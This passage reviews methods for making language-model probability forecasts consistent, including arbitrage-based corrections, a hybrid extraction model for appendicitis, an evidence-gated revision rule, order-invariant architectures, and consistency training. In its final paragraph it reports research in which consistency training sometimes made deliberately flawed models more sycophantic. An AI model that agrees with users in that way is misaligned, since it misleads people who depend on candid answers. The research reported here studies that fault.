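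Telling gpt-oss-120b to count how many past returns fell in each range, and to start from those proportions, greatly increased the conflicts, but supplying the finished counts reduced them. One possible reason is that the model miscounts differently in each session. Adding a news headline about the company also increased the conflicts considerably. A headline can justify changing a forecast, but it doesn't justify giving two ranges probabilities that don't add up.

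### Correcting the estimates afterwards

Paleka and colleagues left the model's prompt alone and corrected its answers. Their ArbitrageForecaster works in three steps:

1. It generates questions that are related to the original by a known rule, such as a rewording or the opposite question.
2. It asks the model for the probability of each one separately.
3. It finds the consistent probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the one for the original question.

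For a rewording, the third step averages the log-odds of the two estimates. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a rewording of it and 70% for a rewording of the rewording. Combining 50% and 60% corrects the first estimate to about 55%, and combining 60% and 70% corrects the second to about 65%. The two estimates are still about ten points apart, as they were before the correction.

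Repeating the correction on its own results narrows the gap between the estimates for a question and its rewording. After four rounds, each estimate draws on five wordings, and the two estimates share four of them. They will therefore tend to agree even if all the underlying estimates are wrong.

Using all ten of the paper's rules takes 49 model calls per question for one round and 49⁴, or nearly 6 million, for four. Paleka and colleagues put the cost of four rounds at about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o mini. They therefore tested only a few combinations on that model, which is now old. These are the average arbitrage metrics and Brier scores on news questions, where lower is better:

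| Correction | Rewordings | Opposites | Conditional, two events | All ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Opposites, four rounds | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewordings, four rounds | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Both, four rounds | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Related evidence, four times | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

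Each correction reduced violations of its own rule. But correcting for opposites more than doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for rewordings improved the Brier score by 0.010, as expected when random errors are averaged out, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers added the correction for opposites. They conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or reduce violations of rules it doesn't use.

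The last row looks the most promising. Under its rule, for example, the probability of a ceasefire holding must equal the average of its probability if talks resume and its probability if they don't, weighted by how likely each case is. Applying the rule makes the model consider a related event, which may be why both accuracy and consistency improved. Paleka and colleagues consider the evidence unclear and suggest comparing the correction with a prompt that simply tells the model to think about the same related questions.

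### Extracting the facts and scoring them separately

In the stock experiment, giving the model finished counts helped. A hybrid design goes further and has a separate model calculate the probability. Bateni and Abdolali built such a system for their appendicitis study. Llama 3.1 8B reads a child's medical note and fills in a form with 36 items, such as temperature, white blood cell count and the diameter of the appendix. A program then deletes impossible values, such as a temperature above 42 °C. Finally, XGBoost, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, calculates the risk from the form. They trained XGBoost on data from 580 earlier patients.

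A language model can extract the facts from a note into a form, which XGBoost then uses to estimate the probability. XGBoost gives the same output for the same form, so if the language model extracts the same facts from two notes, the estimates will be identical, whatever the wording or order. Any remaining inconsistency must come from the extraction.

When Bateni and Abdolali swapped the halves of the notes, the hybrid's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.7% in Regensburg and from 80.7% to 76.4% in Düsseldorf. The totals imply that at least 6% of its answers changed in Regensburg and at least 4% in Düsseldorf. When Llama made the diagnosis itself, at least 19% changed in Regensburg and at least 7% in Düsseldorf. Some of the hybrid's changes were probably correct responses to facts that the rewriting step had altered.

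The hybrid missed two Regensburg cases before the swap and none after it, but its false alarms rose from 28 to 39. The accuracy figures may also be too high, because the form includes the length of the hospital stay, which isn't known when a child arrives. Every count in the system's Düsseldorf results before the swap matches the one given for a different statistical model that worked directly from the original records, which could be a reporting error.

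Extraction can vary between two notes if the model misses a fact in one of them, or interprets "some tenderness" as a positive finding in one and a negative finding in the other. The plausibility check would catch a temperature of 386 °C, but not 36.8 °C in place of 38.6 °C. If a model makes independent errors on 1% of the items, the chance that it fills in all 36 correctly for both notes is 0.99⁷², or 48%. Many of these errors would hardly affect the estimate, but an error in an important item could move it across a threshold.

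These errors are at least easy to check, since a nurse can compare the form with the note. But the form leaves out anything its designers didn't anticipate, and the fixed model can be consistently wrong. The hybrid's expected calibration error was 0.167 in Regensburg and 0.096 in Düsseldorf. The design also needs many past cases with known outcomes, so it is better suited to diagnosing appendicitis than to forecasting a ceasefire.

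### Keeping a revision only when the evidence supports it

Including an earlier estimate in the prompt shifted Qwen3-8B's answers by up to 26 points on average. Zeng and Zhang first tried to reduce this influence with two instructions. One told the model to assess the current evidence before considering the earlier estimate, and the other warned that the earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated. Each reduced the earlier estimate's influence by at most about 1.4 points. The first had no clear effect on accuracy, and the warning increased the average error by 0.39 points.

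They then tested a rule called Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU). The model makes one estimate without seeing its earlier estimate and another after seeing it. A program scores changes in seven breathing measurements to judge whether the patient is getting better or worse. The rule keeps the second estimate if it differs from the first in the same direction as the measurements and the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise it uses the first. For example, if the model estimates 40% without the earlier number and 55% with it, the rule keeps 55% only if the measurements have clearly worsened.

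Without the rule, 60.4% of the revisions that changed the accuracy made it worse, compared with 46.9% of those the rule kept. Keeping the same number of revisions at random gave about 60%, so the rule did select better revisions. But it kept the revised estimate in only 5.63% of assessments, and the final estimates were no more accurate than those the model made without any earlier number. A stricter version kept 1.68%. For this model, it would be simpler to leave the earlier estimate out of the prompt.

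### Models that ignore order

A developer can also build a model whose estimates don't depend on the order of the facts. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) adapts existing language models to read text mixed with unordered sets by changing how they represent position and which tokens can draw on which others. Egressy and Stühmer prove that reordering a set cannot change the output. They report that the adapted models perform as well as or better than the originals, with the same running time.

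A model could guarantee the same estimate for any order of the findings if it restarted its word numbering at one for each finding and processed each finding separately. Its internal record of the woman's blood pressure would then be the same wherever the reading appears in the note. The answer could still draw on all the findings, because attention combines them in a weighted average that does not depend on their order.

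The guarantee covers only the order of the facts, so replacing "pulse" with "heart rate" could still change the estimate. Someone also has to mark which facts form a set, and blood pressure readings taken at different times need to stay labeled with those times. Rounding can still cause tiny differences between estimates. Customers of a commercial service can't make these changes themselves because they don't have access to the model's internals.

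Another way is to train a model to put the facts into a standard order first. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that this approach has limits. Restoring an order requires moving at least one item to an earlier position, but information can't move that way because each token draws only on earlier ones. A model can avoid this problem by writing out a sorted list after reading the note, since all the facts then come before the list. A form with fixed fields also puts the facts into a standard order.

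### Training for consistency

Training for accuracy can improve consistency as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports testing the consistency of Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. The average arbitrage metric for reworded questions fell from 0.030 to 0.020, roughly equivalent to narrowing the gap between two estimates near 50% from 17 points to 14. But for opposite questions it rose from 0.043 to 0.063. Across all the consistency rules, violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage metric and 4% on the frequentist metric.

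Other methods train models directly for consistency. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains models without correct answers, describes an earlier method that takes two prompts with the same meaning and trains the model to respond to each using its output for the other. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations* uses reinforcement learning to reduce the differences between answers to reworded prompts. Neither method requires the correct answer, so the estimates of 22% and 35% could converge on 28% even if the woman's true risk is 10%.

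*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) addresses a different inconsistency. If a model answers the same question repeatedly with its previous answers in context, its probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction, because its own random answers add no information about the question. The paper reports such drift early in a sequence and more stable behaviour later. It uses a special prompt to encourage this stability, then trains the model to reach the stable state without generating the whole sequence. The stable estimates may still differ between wordings of the same question.

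If consistency is the only goal, a model can succeed by giving every patient the same estimate. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for much more consistency training, but they warn about such trivial solutions and recommend rewarding accuracy as well. One option is to minimize

Brier score + λ × (difference between the two estimates)²,

where λ sets the importance of consistency.

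The choice of λ affects how the three models from the start of this discussion rank. The model that always answers 50% has a total of 0.25 at any λ. The inconsistent model, which answers 5% or 35%, has a total of 0.1825 + 0.09λ. If λ is above 0.75, the model that always answers 50% gets the lower total, although its forecasts are worse. The model that answers 20% both times has a lower total than either at any λ, but training may not find it.

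Adding more consistency rules makes trivial solutions harder to reach, but can't exclude them all. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalizing a model by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers to a set of related questions. This penalty detects every violation of the rules of probability among those answers. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% passes every such test. Andrews therefore wants the penalty to supplement other training goals.

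Making a model more consistent can also weaken its other abilities, since some tasks require it to respond to context. Pres and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out when consistency training makes models more reliable and when it makes them too rigid. The training can also strengthen existing faults. They cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), in which it sometimes made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. Researchers had deliberately given these models such faults, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.
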